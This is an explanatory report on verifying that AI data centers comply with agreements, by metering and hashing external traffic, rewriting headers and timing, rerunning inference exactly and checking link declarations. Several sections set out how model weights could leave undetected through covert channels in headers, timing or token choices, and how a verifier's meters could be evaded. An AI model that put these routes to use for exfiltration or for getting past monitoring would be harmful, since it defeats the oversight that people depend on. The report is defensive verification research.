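# Monitoring a Data Center's External Links for Dataset Uploads, Model Exports and Cross-Site Training

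## What crosses a data center's boundary and what a meter can read

External-link monitoring is a proposed way to check what a large AI data center does. Inspectors would measure the data entering and leaving the building and compare the measurements with what the operator has declared. They would look for three flows: training data coming in, copies of a trained model going out, and the repeated exchange of updates that lets two sites train one model together. The proposal comes from AI verification, a young field that studies how parties to an agreement on AI could confirm that the others are keeping it.

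The field borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from cryptography. The prover operates the data center and has to show that it complies. The verifier, which may be a rival state or an international inspectorate, checks whether it does. In the working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Naci Cankaya, a researcher on hardware for AI governance, assumes the hardest case, in which both sides are states with the best hacking abilities in the world. He also assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", willing to cheat only while it can stay hidden. Such a prover gives up on cheating once the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds the expected gain. A check can therefore deter cheating even if it misses some attempts. However, the verifier cannot rely on the prover's own machines or logs, because the prover controls everything inside the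 building.

A declared facility is a data center that the prover has reported to the verifier and opened to the verifier's instruments. Any other data center is an undeclared site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the problem of accounting for all the computing done in known data centers from that of making sure nobody has hidden ones. Instruments on a building's cables help only with the first problem. Cankaya's draft doesn't cover undeclared sites, though Cankaya concedes that they matter a great deal.

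In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping favored "minimum guardrails", but they did not define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific commitment from the November meeting, described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), concerns human involvement in military decisions. No agreement requires either country to open a data center to the other's instruments.

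In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building special-purpose hardware. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but they warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not gone through adversarial testing. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group from the US, China and elsewhere, also write that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others.

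### Links, meters and taps

An external link is any connection that carries data between a data center and the outside world. Network engineers call this traffic north-south, and traffic between machines inside the facility east-west. The research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, updated April 2026) lists answers to users, diagnostics and administrators' logins as north-south traffic. East-west traffic is mostly AI chips exchanging intermediate results and reading from storage.

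*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) places a data center's boundary at the router that connects the building to the long-distance network, so the operator's own network hubs elsewhere are outside it. By the same logic, a private fiber between two of a company's data centers is an external link. A prover who trained a single model across both would depend on such a link.

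There are two reasons to measure traffic at the data center's boundary. First, there is much less to record there than inside. For a group of 256 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, Cankaya puts the capacity of the links to other groups at 204.8 terabits per second (Tb/s). The user traffic leaving the same group is less than one gigabit per second (Gb/s). The first figure is capacity rather than actual traffic, but it is more than 200,000 times the second, which is why Cankaya proposes to capture everything at the boundary and only random samples of the traffic between chips. Second, a few fibers carry everything that enters or leaves the building, however complicated the internet beyond it is.

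Cankaya takes this further and argues that a perfect capture of north-south traffic would make all other instruments unnecessary, because every instruction to the chips and every result has to cross the boundary. The argument assumes that the facility has no other way to communicate and that the instrument captures content. Even then, the boundary is a poor place to observe training, because once the data and code are inside, the chips can train for months without needing outside traffic, until somebody takes the result out. Cankaya and colleagues accept that instruments at the boundary do not directly prevent secret computation but obstruct the removal of its results.

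A meter records how much data passes a link, when and in which direction, but not the content. A network tap copies or intercepts the traffic itself. A passive tap is a piece of glass that diverts perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the light in a fiber to a second fiber. An active tap receives the signal and sends it on, and can delay or rewrite parts of it. With a tap, the verifier can record the content or keep only short fingerprints of it (hashes) for later checking.

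Cost is hardly a reason to choose a meter over taps that give access to the traffic itself. Cankaya estimates that tapping all the external traffic of a 200,000-GPU data center, which would itself cost about $9.3 billion, would take about $885,000 of hardware, even if that traffic were a hundred times larger than expected. The estimate leaves out the physical security needed to stop anyone from running a cable around the taps. The better reason to use a meter is that it exposes less, so a prover with trade secrets and customers' data to protect can accept a byte counter more easily than a device through which every prompt and answer passes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) mentions joint monitoring of data-center traffic only briefly, as a possible complement to jointly watched gates and fences that would reduce the risk of someone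 improperly moving a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### What a meter records and what encryption hides

Data crosses a link in packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the data being sent, and several layers of headers around it. The headers contain the packet's destination and the information needed to reassemble longer messages and detect errors. A meter that counts bytes and reads the outermost addresses provides five kinds of information.

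- Volume: the number of bytes that passed in an hour, a day or a year.
- Rate: the number of bits per second. This depends on the interval over which the meter averages. A transfer that fills a 600 Gb/s connection for 13 seconds adds only about 27 Gb/s to a five-minute average.
- Direction: how much of the traffic came in and how much went out.
- Timing: when a flow starts and stops, and whether it repeats.
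- Endpoints: the network addresses at the two ends. These identify machines, and often not the final ones. Cankaya notes that customers' encrypted connections typically end at servers which the provider runs closer to its users, so a meter at the data center would mostly record the provider's own addresses.

Encryption scrambles the payload but leaves all five largely intact. It hides whether a stream carries chat answers, video or model weights. Well-encrypted data looks random whatever its content, so two files of the same size, sent at the same speed to the same address, produce the same meter readings.

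It is unclear how much of the traffic at the boundary is encrypted in practice. Cankaya's research note describes it as often readable, because the provider has already removed the customer's encryption further out. Cankaya and colleagues, writing in the same month, describe packets as arriving at the building encrypted, because modern operators encrypt what they send between their own sites. Practice may differ between operators. It is safer for an agreement to assume that the traffic is encrypted, since the prover decides what to encrypt. A prover can hand over keys after a connection has closed, unless the chips manage the keys in a sealed enclave that even the operator cannot open. But the keys are useful only to a verifier who has a recording or a fingerprint to compare with the decrypted data, and a meter keeps neither.

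### The three flows

Since a meter gives no access to content, the verifier has to recognize each flow by its size, its direction and its rhythm.

A training dataset enters the data center either all at once before training starts or in portions during training. Once it is inside, the prover can use it for any number of training runs. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An English token takes about four bytes as plain text, so 20 trillion tokens take about 80 terabytes (TB). Collections of images and video can reach petabytes (1 PB is 1,000 TB).

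A model export sends a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, out of the data center. For a model with a trillion parameters, the checkpoint takes 1 TB at one byte per parameter and 2 TB at two bytes. Including the extra state needed to resume training makes it several times larger, but that state isn't needed to use the model elsewhere. An export has no regular timing and needs to succeed only once, so it is the hardest of the three activities to recognize from a traffic pattern.

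Sites that train a model together send each other roughly equal amounts of data for as long as the training lasts. In the conventional method, they combine their updates after every training step, and each update is about as large as the model. If an update is 1 TB and a step lasts ten seconds, the link must carry 800 Gb/s continuously in each direction. Low-communication training methods need far less bandwidth because they synchronize much less often and compress what they send. The same few endpoints still exchange data repeatedly, though, and a meter can register that pattern.

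### How long a transfer takes

The time that a transfer needs follows from its size and the speed of the link:

time in seconds = bytes × 8 / rate in bits per second

The factor of eight accounts for file sizes being in bytes and link speeds in bits. A terabyte here is 10^12 bytes. The formula assumes the transfer uses the whole link, and in practice headers add a little data.

| Amount of data | at 1 Gb/s | at 100 Gb/s | at 600 Gb/s |
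|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (a large model's weights) | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 80 TB (twenty trillion tokens of text) | 7.4 days | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| 1 PB (a large image or video collection) | 93 days | 22 hours | 3.7 hours |

Of the three speeds, Cankaya and colleagues give 100 Gb/s as typical for a single link at a data center's edge. The highest, 600 Gb/s, is roughly what a very large facility would need to serve text to its users, and the lowest, 1 Gb/s, is a little more than one group of 256 GPUs would need.

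A facility with links of this size can move a model in seconds or minutes. The verifier cannot count on anyone noticing a transfer in time to intervene, and will usually have to work from the record afterwards. That record may not show a high rate, because a sender with enough time can send the data slowly. By the same formula, sending 80 TB over thirty days takes an average of about 250 megabits per second (Mb/s), a quarter of the speed of the slowest link in the table. A verifier who looks only for peaks will miss a transfer like this, but a running total of the data sent would reveal it.

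Transfer times are also why the discussion centers on cables. One of the fastest demonstrated ways to get data out of a computer with no network connection is to pick up radio emissions from its memory. Cankaya puts the speed of this method at about 1,000 bits per second from three meters away in a laboratory. At that speed, 1 TB would take about 250 years.

### Normal traffic for a facility that serves text

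Whether a flow stands out depends on what else the link carries. Operators do not publish this, and Cankaya writes that concrete data on what makes up an AI cluster's external traffic were unavailable. The alternative is to calculate it from what the chips can produce.

Cankaya starts from a commercial unit of 32 servers with eight GPUs each, and from performance figures that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released for its own service. In that service, some servers read users' prompts and others write the answers, with each writing server producing about 14,800 tokens per second. In DeepSeek's proportions, 26 of the 32 servers would write and six would read, so the unit would produce about 385,000 tokens per second.

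The tokens themselves are small, but the packaging is not. In the streaming format that OpenAI uses, which lets an answer appear on the screen word by word, every token travels in a message of its own, with an identifier, a time stamp, the model's name and several other fields. Cankaya counts 228 characters for a message whose only content is the word "Hello", and rounds up to 250 bytes. Then:

385,000 tokens/s × 250 bytes × 8 = 0.77 Gb/s for 256 GPUs

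A facility with 200,000 GPUs contains about 780 such units and sends out about 600 Gb/s.

Cankaya and colleagues get nearly the same result with rounder numbers. They assume 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second at 200 bytes per token, which gives 40 gigabytes per second, or 320 Gb/s. For 200,000 GPUs, the total is 640 Gb/s. The agreement between the two calculations is only limited support for the result, because both rely on DeepSeek's performance figures and OpenAI's message format. Both also assume GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, and chips that produce more tokens per second would raise the result proportionally.

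Inbound traffic is much smaller because each prompt arrives in one piece with a single wrapper. The six reading servers take in about 442,000 tokens per second, slightly more than the unit writes. At four bytes per token, Cankaya calculates 1.8 megabytes per second for the unit, or about 11 Gb/s for 200,000 GPUs. A text service using this format therefore sends out about fifty times as much data as it receives.

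Almost all of that imbalance comes from the way tokens are formatted for streaming. A model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, and roughly 17 bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of about 150,000. The streamed message uses 250 bytes, or 2,000 bits, for the same information. A provider that sent only token numbers would cut its outbound traffic by a factor of about 118 (2,000 / 17), from 600 Gb/s to about 5 Gb/s. More data would then come in than go out, although the facility was doing the same work for the same users. Even sending ten tokens per message instead of one would cut outbound traffic almost tenfold, and Cankaya and colleagues expect users would hardly notice.

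Uses other than text generation can raise outbound traffic. In Cankaya's tests with a fast image generator, a GPU produced about 300 times as much output data per hour as it would with a language model. The comparison seems to be with bare text, since Cankaya adds that the increase is of the same order as the packaging overhead of streamed tokens. An image service might then send about as much data as a text service with that overhead, or a few times more, depending on compression. Video produces even more data. Backup and log traffic depends little on the number of users. Copying 1 PB a day to another site takes a constant 93 Gb/s, and a provider that stores a copy of every streamed message at another site doubles its outbound traffic.

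Cankaya therefore calls the 600 Gb/s a minimum for a facility whose chips all serve text at full capacity, and allows for real traffic a hundred times larger, or 60 Tb/s, when estimating costs. That upper figure is four orders of magnitude above the figure for the compact format, so a verifier could not take a standard figure for normal traffic from the literature and apply it to a particular building. The figure has to come from the prover's declaration of what the facility does and which formats it uses to send results, and the verifier needs some way to test that declaration. A facility that only trains models has no users to answer, so its links could carry almost no traffic apart from administration, logs and backups.

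### What a verifier can conclude from the record

A meter can most reliably set an upper limit on what left over a link. If a link carried 200 GB out in a year, no 1 TB file left over it, regardless of encryption. The limit is less useful when legitimate traffic is heavy. A facility sending 600 Gb/s transmits about 6.5 PB a day, enough for about 6,500 copies of a 1 TB model. A single copy would add only 0.015 percent to that total, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation in demand. An incoming dataset would be far easier to notice on the same links, at least for a text service, because 80 TB is about two thirds of a normal day's inbound traffic.

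A flow's endpoints and timing narrow down its purpose further. A flow of equal size in both directions, to one address, at regular intervals for six weeks, does not look like customers asking questions. It could be synchronization or two storage systems keeping copies of each other's files, and the verifier cannot tell which from the meter. Cankaya's draft describes a related problem with taps, in which a mismatch between fingerprint and data may come from cheating, a faulty memory chip or a mistake in the checking software. Deterrence weakens if the prover can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but the agreement collapses under false alarms if the verifier treats every anomaly as a violation. The draft proposes learning the typical false alarms in tests beforehand and agreeing in advance on a series of steps by which the prover discloses more until both sides can settle the cause. A verifier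 with a meter would need those steps sooner and more often, because an unusual flow on a meter is a reason to question the prover but seldom shows the cause by itself.

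## The Secure Gateway Device and the recording of all declared traffic

A verifier needs evidence of what an unusual flow contained, but the prover has good reasons not to hand over the content. Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device in April 2026 to meet both needs. It is a network tap that computes hashes, or short fingerprints, of everything entering or leaving the data center and sends the verifier only the hashes. The prover keeps the data. Months later, the verifier can pick any hash and require the prover to submit the data behind it to a sealed facility, which checks the data against the declared work.

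Each hash acts as a commitment. The prover cannot substitute more innocent data later, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. Hashing the content does not address information hidden in a packet's headers or timing, so the device also rewrites and delays the traffic.

### A packet's path through the device

A customer's prompt usually arrives encrypted. It passes through the router at the building's boundary, a gateway that decrypts it, and then the Secure Gateway Device before reaching the internal network and the AI chips. The answer takes the same route in reverse, so the device handles it before the gateway encrypts it. The gateway is in effect part of the outside network, and the design assumes that the chips connect to the outside only through the device.

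A very large facility would need many of these devices, perhaps one per pod (a group of AI chips joined by fast connections). Each device has to store the state of every open connection it handles, so a single central one would need too much fast memory.

**Rewriting the headers.** Internet protocols let the sender choose some header fields, such as the port number that identifies a connection, and these fields can carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one free bit per connection, at 1,000 connections a second, can carry about 10 megabytes a day. A component called an active warden overwrites these fields and sets all padding to zero. It keeps a table of the original and replacement values, about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program.

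**Generating random numbers together.** The replacement values have to be random. A fixed rule would be easy to check later, but outsiders could predict the values and hijack connections. If one party generated the values alone, it could hide a message in them. Each party's machine therefore picks a number and commits to it before either reveals its choice. The device combines the two numbers bit by bit, and the result is random as long as one party picked at random. The machines prepare long lists of these numbers in advance, so no packet has to wait, and use them in strict order. Both parties receive a copy of the outgoing packets and can check that the warden used the next number on the list.

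**Releasing packets on a schedule.** The gaps between packets can also carry information, so the device buffers packets and sends them on a fixed timetable. It also regenerates the light signal, which removes any message in the signal's physical properties. The number of packets sent in each window is another possible channel. For example, a 100 Gb/s link can carry up to 625,000 small packets in 10 milliseconds, so a sender who varied that number could convey about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits per second. The order of packets from different connections could convey far more, since the prover controls all the outgoing connections. The proposed solution is to fix both the order and the number of packets per connection in each window. Only the opening and closing of connections would then carry information. Users would hardly notice the buffering delay, because a model typically takes 10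 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token.

The device hashes only the payloads, since the warden has changed the headers. Each hash covers an agreed number of packets. If every packet had its own hash, the verifier would have to store an enormous number of hashes, and if one hash covered a whole month, the prover would have to account for a month of traffic in every challenge.

Hashing packets in groups also helps protect the prover from a verifier who tries to guess their contents. If each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try all plausible sequences of up to about seven tokens in a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per message. Alternatively, having each hash cover 100 packets would remove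 the problem even with one token per packet.

The hashes travel to the verifier over a dedicated fiber. A passive splitter on that fiber gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, and the prover can recompute the hashes from its own records. Each party records when the hashes arrive.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

The hash processor belongs to the verifier but handles the prover's unencrypted traffic, and inspecting the chip would not settle whether it is safe. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, cites researchers who built malicious circuits by altering only the chemical doping of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival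 states could both trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

The gateway design avoids this problem by controlling the wires. A corrupted hash processor could send the prover's secrets along with the hashes, but the prover reads the same fiber and would notice any extra data. The processor could also hide a message in the timing or brightness of the signal. To prevent that, the hashes pass through a second re-timing stage, which the prover controls. The prover might use this stage to alter or drop hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the stage's output to the verifier's processor for comparison.

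Each party thus relies on its own electronics and a few optical parts. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which both parties can examine under a microscope. The prover might also worry that the verifier's equipment could edit the traffic, for instance by changing an instruction to the chips. In his research note on network taps, Cankaya proposes that the prover install passive taps before and after the device and compare the two streams.

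If a comparison fails, the verifier's processor would have to raise an alarm from inside a building that the prover controls. Cankaya lists a sufficiently secure alarm channel among the unsolved problems.

### Encrypted traffic and later disclosure of keys

Placing the device behind the gateway avoids much of the difficulty with encryption, but some operators also encrypt traffic between the gateway and the chips. In that case, the device hashes the encrypted data. These hashes are just as binding, but the prover has to store the keys with its records and give them to the evaluation facility when challenged, after the session has ended. A prover who could choose the keys freely could hide information in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating them jointly, like the random header values.

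This fails if the keys never leave a sealed enclave on the chip. According to Cankaya, if those keys are temporary, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them after the session. The prover could then answer a challenge with data that nobody can decrypt and have a legitimate technical excuse. An agreement could require traffic on the tapped links to be unencrypted. Alternatively, the tap could decrypt and re-encrypt each connection, but this would be more complex and slow the traffic somewhat. In April 2026, most AI chips did not encrypt the traffic between them, but Nvidia was moving toward sealed environments that span whole systems.

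### Challenging a hash

The prover needs an index that links every hash to the prompts and answers it covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 one-token packets, and the facility sends answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts at token 31 of the second answer. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover has to submit both prompts, both answers and the positions of the tokens.

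Cankaya and colleagues leave the evaluation facility outside the scope of their design, but Cankaya's working paper describes one. It would stand inside the prover's own data center, cut off from all networks, so that confidential data never has to leave the building. It would hold three small computer clusters from separate suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.

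1. The verifier sends the chosen hashes in over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the data behind them, along with the model, software versions and settings that it says it used.
3. Each cluster hashes the data and compares the result with the original commitment.
4. Each cluster runs the model again on the recorded prompt and checks whether it produces the recorded answer.
5. Software screens the work for violations of the agreement, such as the use of an unapproved model.
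6. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, both parties receive a minimal result, which by default could consist of only the challenged hashes.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which neither side can trust. In this setup, a simple trusted computer passes the prompt to an untrusted AI chip but withholds the answer the prover claims to have sent, so even a corrupted chip can produce a matching answer only by doing the computation.

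If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the prover has failed the challenge. A rerun that gives a different answer is more ambiguous and calls for an investigation, because the prover may have declared false settings, the equipment may have malfunctioned or the chips may have been doing something else. If the clusters disagree, they release nothing, and the disagreement also calls for an investigation. A dishonest cluster could cause disagreements on purpose, and each one would reveal about one bit of information to the verifier, so the parties would have to agree on how many to tolerate.

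### What hashes establish that byte counts cannot

The rerun is essential because a prover who had smuggled out a checkpoint could supply the file that matches the hash as easily as it could supply a chat answer. A chat answer follows from a prompt, a model and its settings, but no declared prompt leads to a file of model weights. Backups and logs have no prompt to rerun, but the evaluation facility can open them and check whether they contain what the prover declared, which a meter cannot do.

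The verifier doesn't have to check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier challenges *n* of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This depends on the number of challenges and hardly at all on total traffic. For a prover who wants to send out a single 1 TB model, though, the relevant fraction is only 0.015 percent of a day's traffic at 600 Gb/s. The table applies the formula to that case and to two larger fractions, assuming every hash covers the same amount of data.

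| Hashes challenged | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.015% false (one 1 TB export in a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 4% |
| 3,200 | over 99.9% | 96% | 38% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The verifier would therefore need around 20,000 challenges for every day of traffic to be 95 percent sure of catching a single export. This seems feasible. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that rerunning 3,200 typical exchanges a day with a large model would take about three server processors, or around thirty once the extra work of imitating the original chips is included. At the higher rate, 20,000 exchanges a day would take fewer than 200 processors. A chance of detection well below 95 percent might also deter a prover who wants to stay hidden.

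### Cost

Cankaya estimates that taps for 60 Tb/s of external traffic would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the site's $9.3 billion cost. The estimate covers about 300 optical transceivers at $450 each and 150 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) at $5,000 each. The buyer configures an FPGA's circuits after the chip is manufactured, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant a backdoor in advance.

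Storage costs more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a facility with 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,260 petabytes of outgoing text in a year if every token had its own wrapper. Storing it all would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. They call this a pessimistic upper bound because compression and more compact formats could reduce it by orders of magnitude.

However, the two estimates make different assumptions about traffic. If a facility sent 60 Tb/s for a year, storing all of it at the same price per drive would cost about €4.2 billion, nearly half as much as the site itself. Much of that traffic would probably be backups and other files that the prover keeps anyway, and an agreement could set a shorter storage period. Still, whether recording everything is cheap depends on what the traffic consists of.

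The $885,000 excludes physical security, installation and the engineers' time. A failed device cuts off the chips behind it, and Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 GPUs could bring in about $100,000 a day, so an operator would want spare hardware in place.

### Precedents and what exists so far

Stock exchanges already record traffic in a similar way. Cankaya reports that Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, uses 60 FPGA-based devices from Arista to copy, timestamp and store its network traffic. European financial rules require such records, and traders sometimes have an incentive to hide what they did. The comparison supports the claim that hardware can capture traffic on fast links without loss and produce records that hold up in a legal dispute. It is weaker evidence that the hardware would work between parties that distrust each other, since an exchange does not have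 to treat its regulator as a hostile intelligence service. The FPGA network cards that Germany and NATO have approved for secret networks have the same limitation, because one side owns and trusts the equipment.

Nobody has built the Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a simulation in Python that processed about 39 Mb/s, and a single 100 Gb/s link is about 2,600 times faster. They attribute the gap to the software and point out that others have built the main components at full speed. For example, researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into an active warden called NetWarden, which removes hidden messages from headers and timing at 100 Gb/s. But they designed it for a single owner who trusts the device. According to Cankaya, a treaty would probably need a warden built into the circuits of an FPGA, and none exists yet. Engineers also need to do more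 work on the cross-checks between the two parties' processors, and specialists need to try to break them.

The authors think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Taps for the much faster traffic inside a data center will take longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a paper from November on hardware for proving what AI systems have computed, notes that a recent blueprint for verifying training still lists taps that run at full link speed as an open problem.

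### What could still leak through model outputs

Even with clean headers and regular timing, the answers can carry hidden information. Models pick tokens partly at random, and small rounding differences between chips can change which token comes out. A rerun may therefore differ from the original answer even if the prover is honest. The verifier has to tolerate some differences, and a dishonest prover could hide data in them.

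Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured how much room this leaves. In their scheme the random seed is fixed, so that a rerun should produce nearly the same tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, checking the answers in this way reduced the hidden capacity to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum. With a maximum of about 17 bits per token, that is slightly under 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues apply the rounded figure to 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

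200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second, or 40 Mb/s

At that speed, 1 TB would leave the facility in about 2.3 days. This estimate is for the worst case, in which every chip serves text at full capacity and the prover manipulates every answer. Manipulating every answer is realistic if the operator itself is cheating.

Rinberg and colleagues were more optimistic about the same reduction. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. But they were considering a provider with far less traffic, defending itself against an intruder. Because the leak is a fixed share of the output, it grows with the facility, so a safeguard that lasts months at a small provider might last only days at one of the largest sites.

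Later work made small leaks easier to detect but did not eliminate them. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) combined weak evidence from many answers. In tests on four models, their method caught a less informed attacker every time, usually within 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. When the attacker knew the random seed, as a prover running its own chips might well, some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token went unnoticed for all 250 answers in the test. At 0.03 bits per token, the 200,000-GPU facility would still lose 1 TB in about eight days. But a verifier could pool far more than 250 answers, so the test does not show that such a leak would stay hidden for eight days.

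### Reproducible inference as a remedy

Cankaya and colleagues propose removing the tolerance by making the model's computations exactly repeatable. The rounding differences arise because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. If the prover records these details, the verifier can repeat the additions in the same order.

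Cankaya tested this with standard software on Nvidia GPUs. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave results identical to the last bit, except with some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPUs on ordinary processors. Its results exactly matched the GPUs' on blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, including all 71 million intermediate values compared in one test. The prover would have to log little beyond what it already knows, mainly one extra number for each step of the computation.

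The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include most of the leading models. Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic. The tests covered only inference on Nvidia chips, so they do not show that a verifier could repeat a training run. The random seeds would also need an agreed source, since the prover could encode information in anything it can choose freely.

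With exact reruns, a single wrong token in a challenged answer would be evidence of a false record or a fault, and the prover could no longer blame rounding. Tampering would still go undetected in answers the verifier never picks, but the prover would risk exposure with each answer it altered. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest an alternative, in which a warden adds just enough random noise to the model's choice of tokens to make any hidden message unreadable.

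Smaller leaks would remain. A prover could pretend that a chip had failed and encode information in where the answer breaks off. Based on the failure rate in Meta's training of Llama 3, the authors expect about 96 genuine failures a day among 200,000 GPUs, enough to hide roughly 1,000 bits a day. Cankaya guesses in a research note that strict rules for all outgoing traffic could hold the total leak to around 100 bits per second. Sending 1 TB at that speed would take about 2,500 years. The guess isn't based on measurements of real traffic, and such a low figure presumably requires exact reruns.

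### Inbound traffic and hidden computation

All of these limits apply to outbound traffic. The device also hashes inbound traffic so the verifier can challenge it later, but Cankaya and colleagues do not try to limit hidden messages in it. Users can type or upload anything, and no computation can predict what a prompt should have been. A warden could in principle reword prompts and alter images while preserving their meaning, but this might make the service worse, and the paper leaves it for future work. A verifier should therefore assume that the prover can get instructions and some data to the chips unnoticed.

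The chips could then do work that the prover never declared, since the device only obstructs the removal of the results. It is a serious obstacle to removing a large result, such as a trained model. The prover also could not easily use the model to serve customers from inside the facility, because reruns with the declared model would give different answers.

Short results are much harder to stop. A text of 1,000 tokens is about 17,000 bits, which would take less than three minutes to send even at 100 bits per second. If the hidden work is a search for one valuable answer, such as a flaw in another country's software, the device offers little protection. The paper calls for more research on which hidden workloads could do damage with so little output.

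They also argue that enough successful challenges would leave the prover no spare chip time for hidden work. That holds only if the declared work keeps the chips almost fully occupied. If it uses 60 percent of their capacity, the prover could have used the other 40 percent for anything. To rule this out, the verifier would need evidence from inside the building, such as samples of the traffic between chips or measurements of how busy the chips were.

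## Checking the declared links against the building

A byte counter and the gateway device each record only the traffic that passes through them, so their records can be accurate and still omit traffic on a cable that bypasses them. The verifier therefore needs a link declaration, the prover's list of every external link with its capacity, route and purpose, and a way to check that list against the building. Nuclear inspectors have done similar checks for decades, with rooms and pipes instead of cables.

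### How nuclear inspectors check a plant's design

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Part of that work is design information verification, in which a state describes a plant's design and inspectors compare the description with the plant. The IAEA explains most of the procedure in its safeguards glossary:

1. The state sends preliminary information as soon as it decides to build the plant, and adds detail during design, construction and commissioning.
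2. It fills in a standard questionnaire for that type of plant. The answers cover the layout, the quantity and flow of nuclear material, the features that contain the material and the procedures for keeping account of it.
3. The agency examines the answers for gaps. It also lists the essential equipment, meaning the items that affect what the plant can do and how much material it holds.
4. Inspectors visit the plant and compare it with the answers.
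5. The state submits a new questionnaire when it plans a relevant modification or significantly changes the design or operation. This duty lasts through decommissioning.

Starting early matters because finished walls and floors hide what is behind them. Baker and colleagues describe visits during construction as a way to make sure a plant has no hidden rooms or piping. An IAEA guide for states (2014) includes an example for plants under construction or modification. The checks are routine. The disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace reports 676 of them between July 2021 and June 2022, alongside 2,262 inspections.

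Iraq is a well-known example of what such checks can miss. The IAEA had been applying comprehensive safeguards for about 20 years when it uncovered a hidden nuclear program there in 1991. Inspectors learn nothing about undeclared work by comparing a declared plant with its declared design, however carefully they do it. In 1993 the agency started a program to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to a new model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues (1994), writing for the US Department of Energy, described the new goal as assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

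The agency still distinguishes between the two conclusions. For 45 countries that had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, it concluded only that the declared material remained in peaceful use, according to Hiroshima for Peace. A verifier with nothing but meters on declared links can reach only the equivalent of that weaker conclusion.

Nuclear inspectors can also detect past work with uranium from the particles it leaves behind. According to a report by the IAEA (2023), the agency's board asked Iran to explain man-made uranium particles found at three undeclared locations. But a fiber that carried a model last month looks the same as one that carried nothing, so a data center verifier would have to find the link itself or the equipment attached to it.

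### What a link declaration would contain

Harack and colleagues think that a prover has "ample tools" to show which hardware a building contains and how it is connected, since arms control agreements already rely on inspecting buildings and equipment. The table shows how the nuclear questionnaire might apply to external links. A transceiver, which appears in several rows, converts electrical signals into light and back.

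| Item | What the prover would declare | How the verifier could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cable entries | Every opening in the walls, floor and roof, including empty ducts and openings for power and water | Compare the drawings with the building during construction, then inspect both sides of the outer walls and seal unused ducts |
| Cables | The route and owner of each cable and the number of fibers in it | Open the cable where it enters and count the fibers |
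| Lit fibers | The capacity and purpose of each fiber in use | Follow each fiber to a meter |
| Unlit fibers | Where each unused fiber ends | Send a test pulse to measure the fiber's length, then cut or seal the end |
| Equipment at each end | The transceivers, their top speed, the ports they occupy and the site at the far end | Compare serial numbers inside the building, and visit the far end or send a test signal from it |
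| Wireless connections | Satellite dishes, antennas, cellular modems and short-range radios | Inspect the roof and the halls, and survey the building for radio signals |
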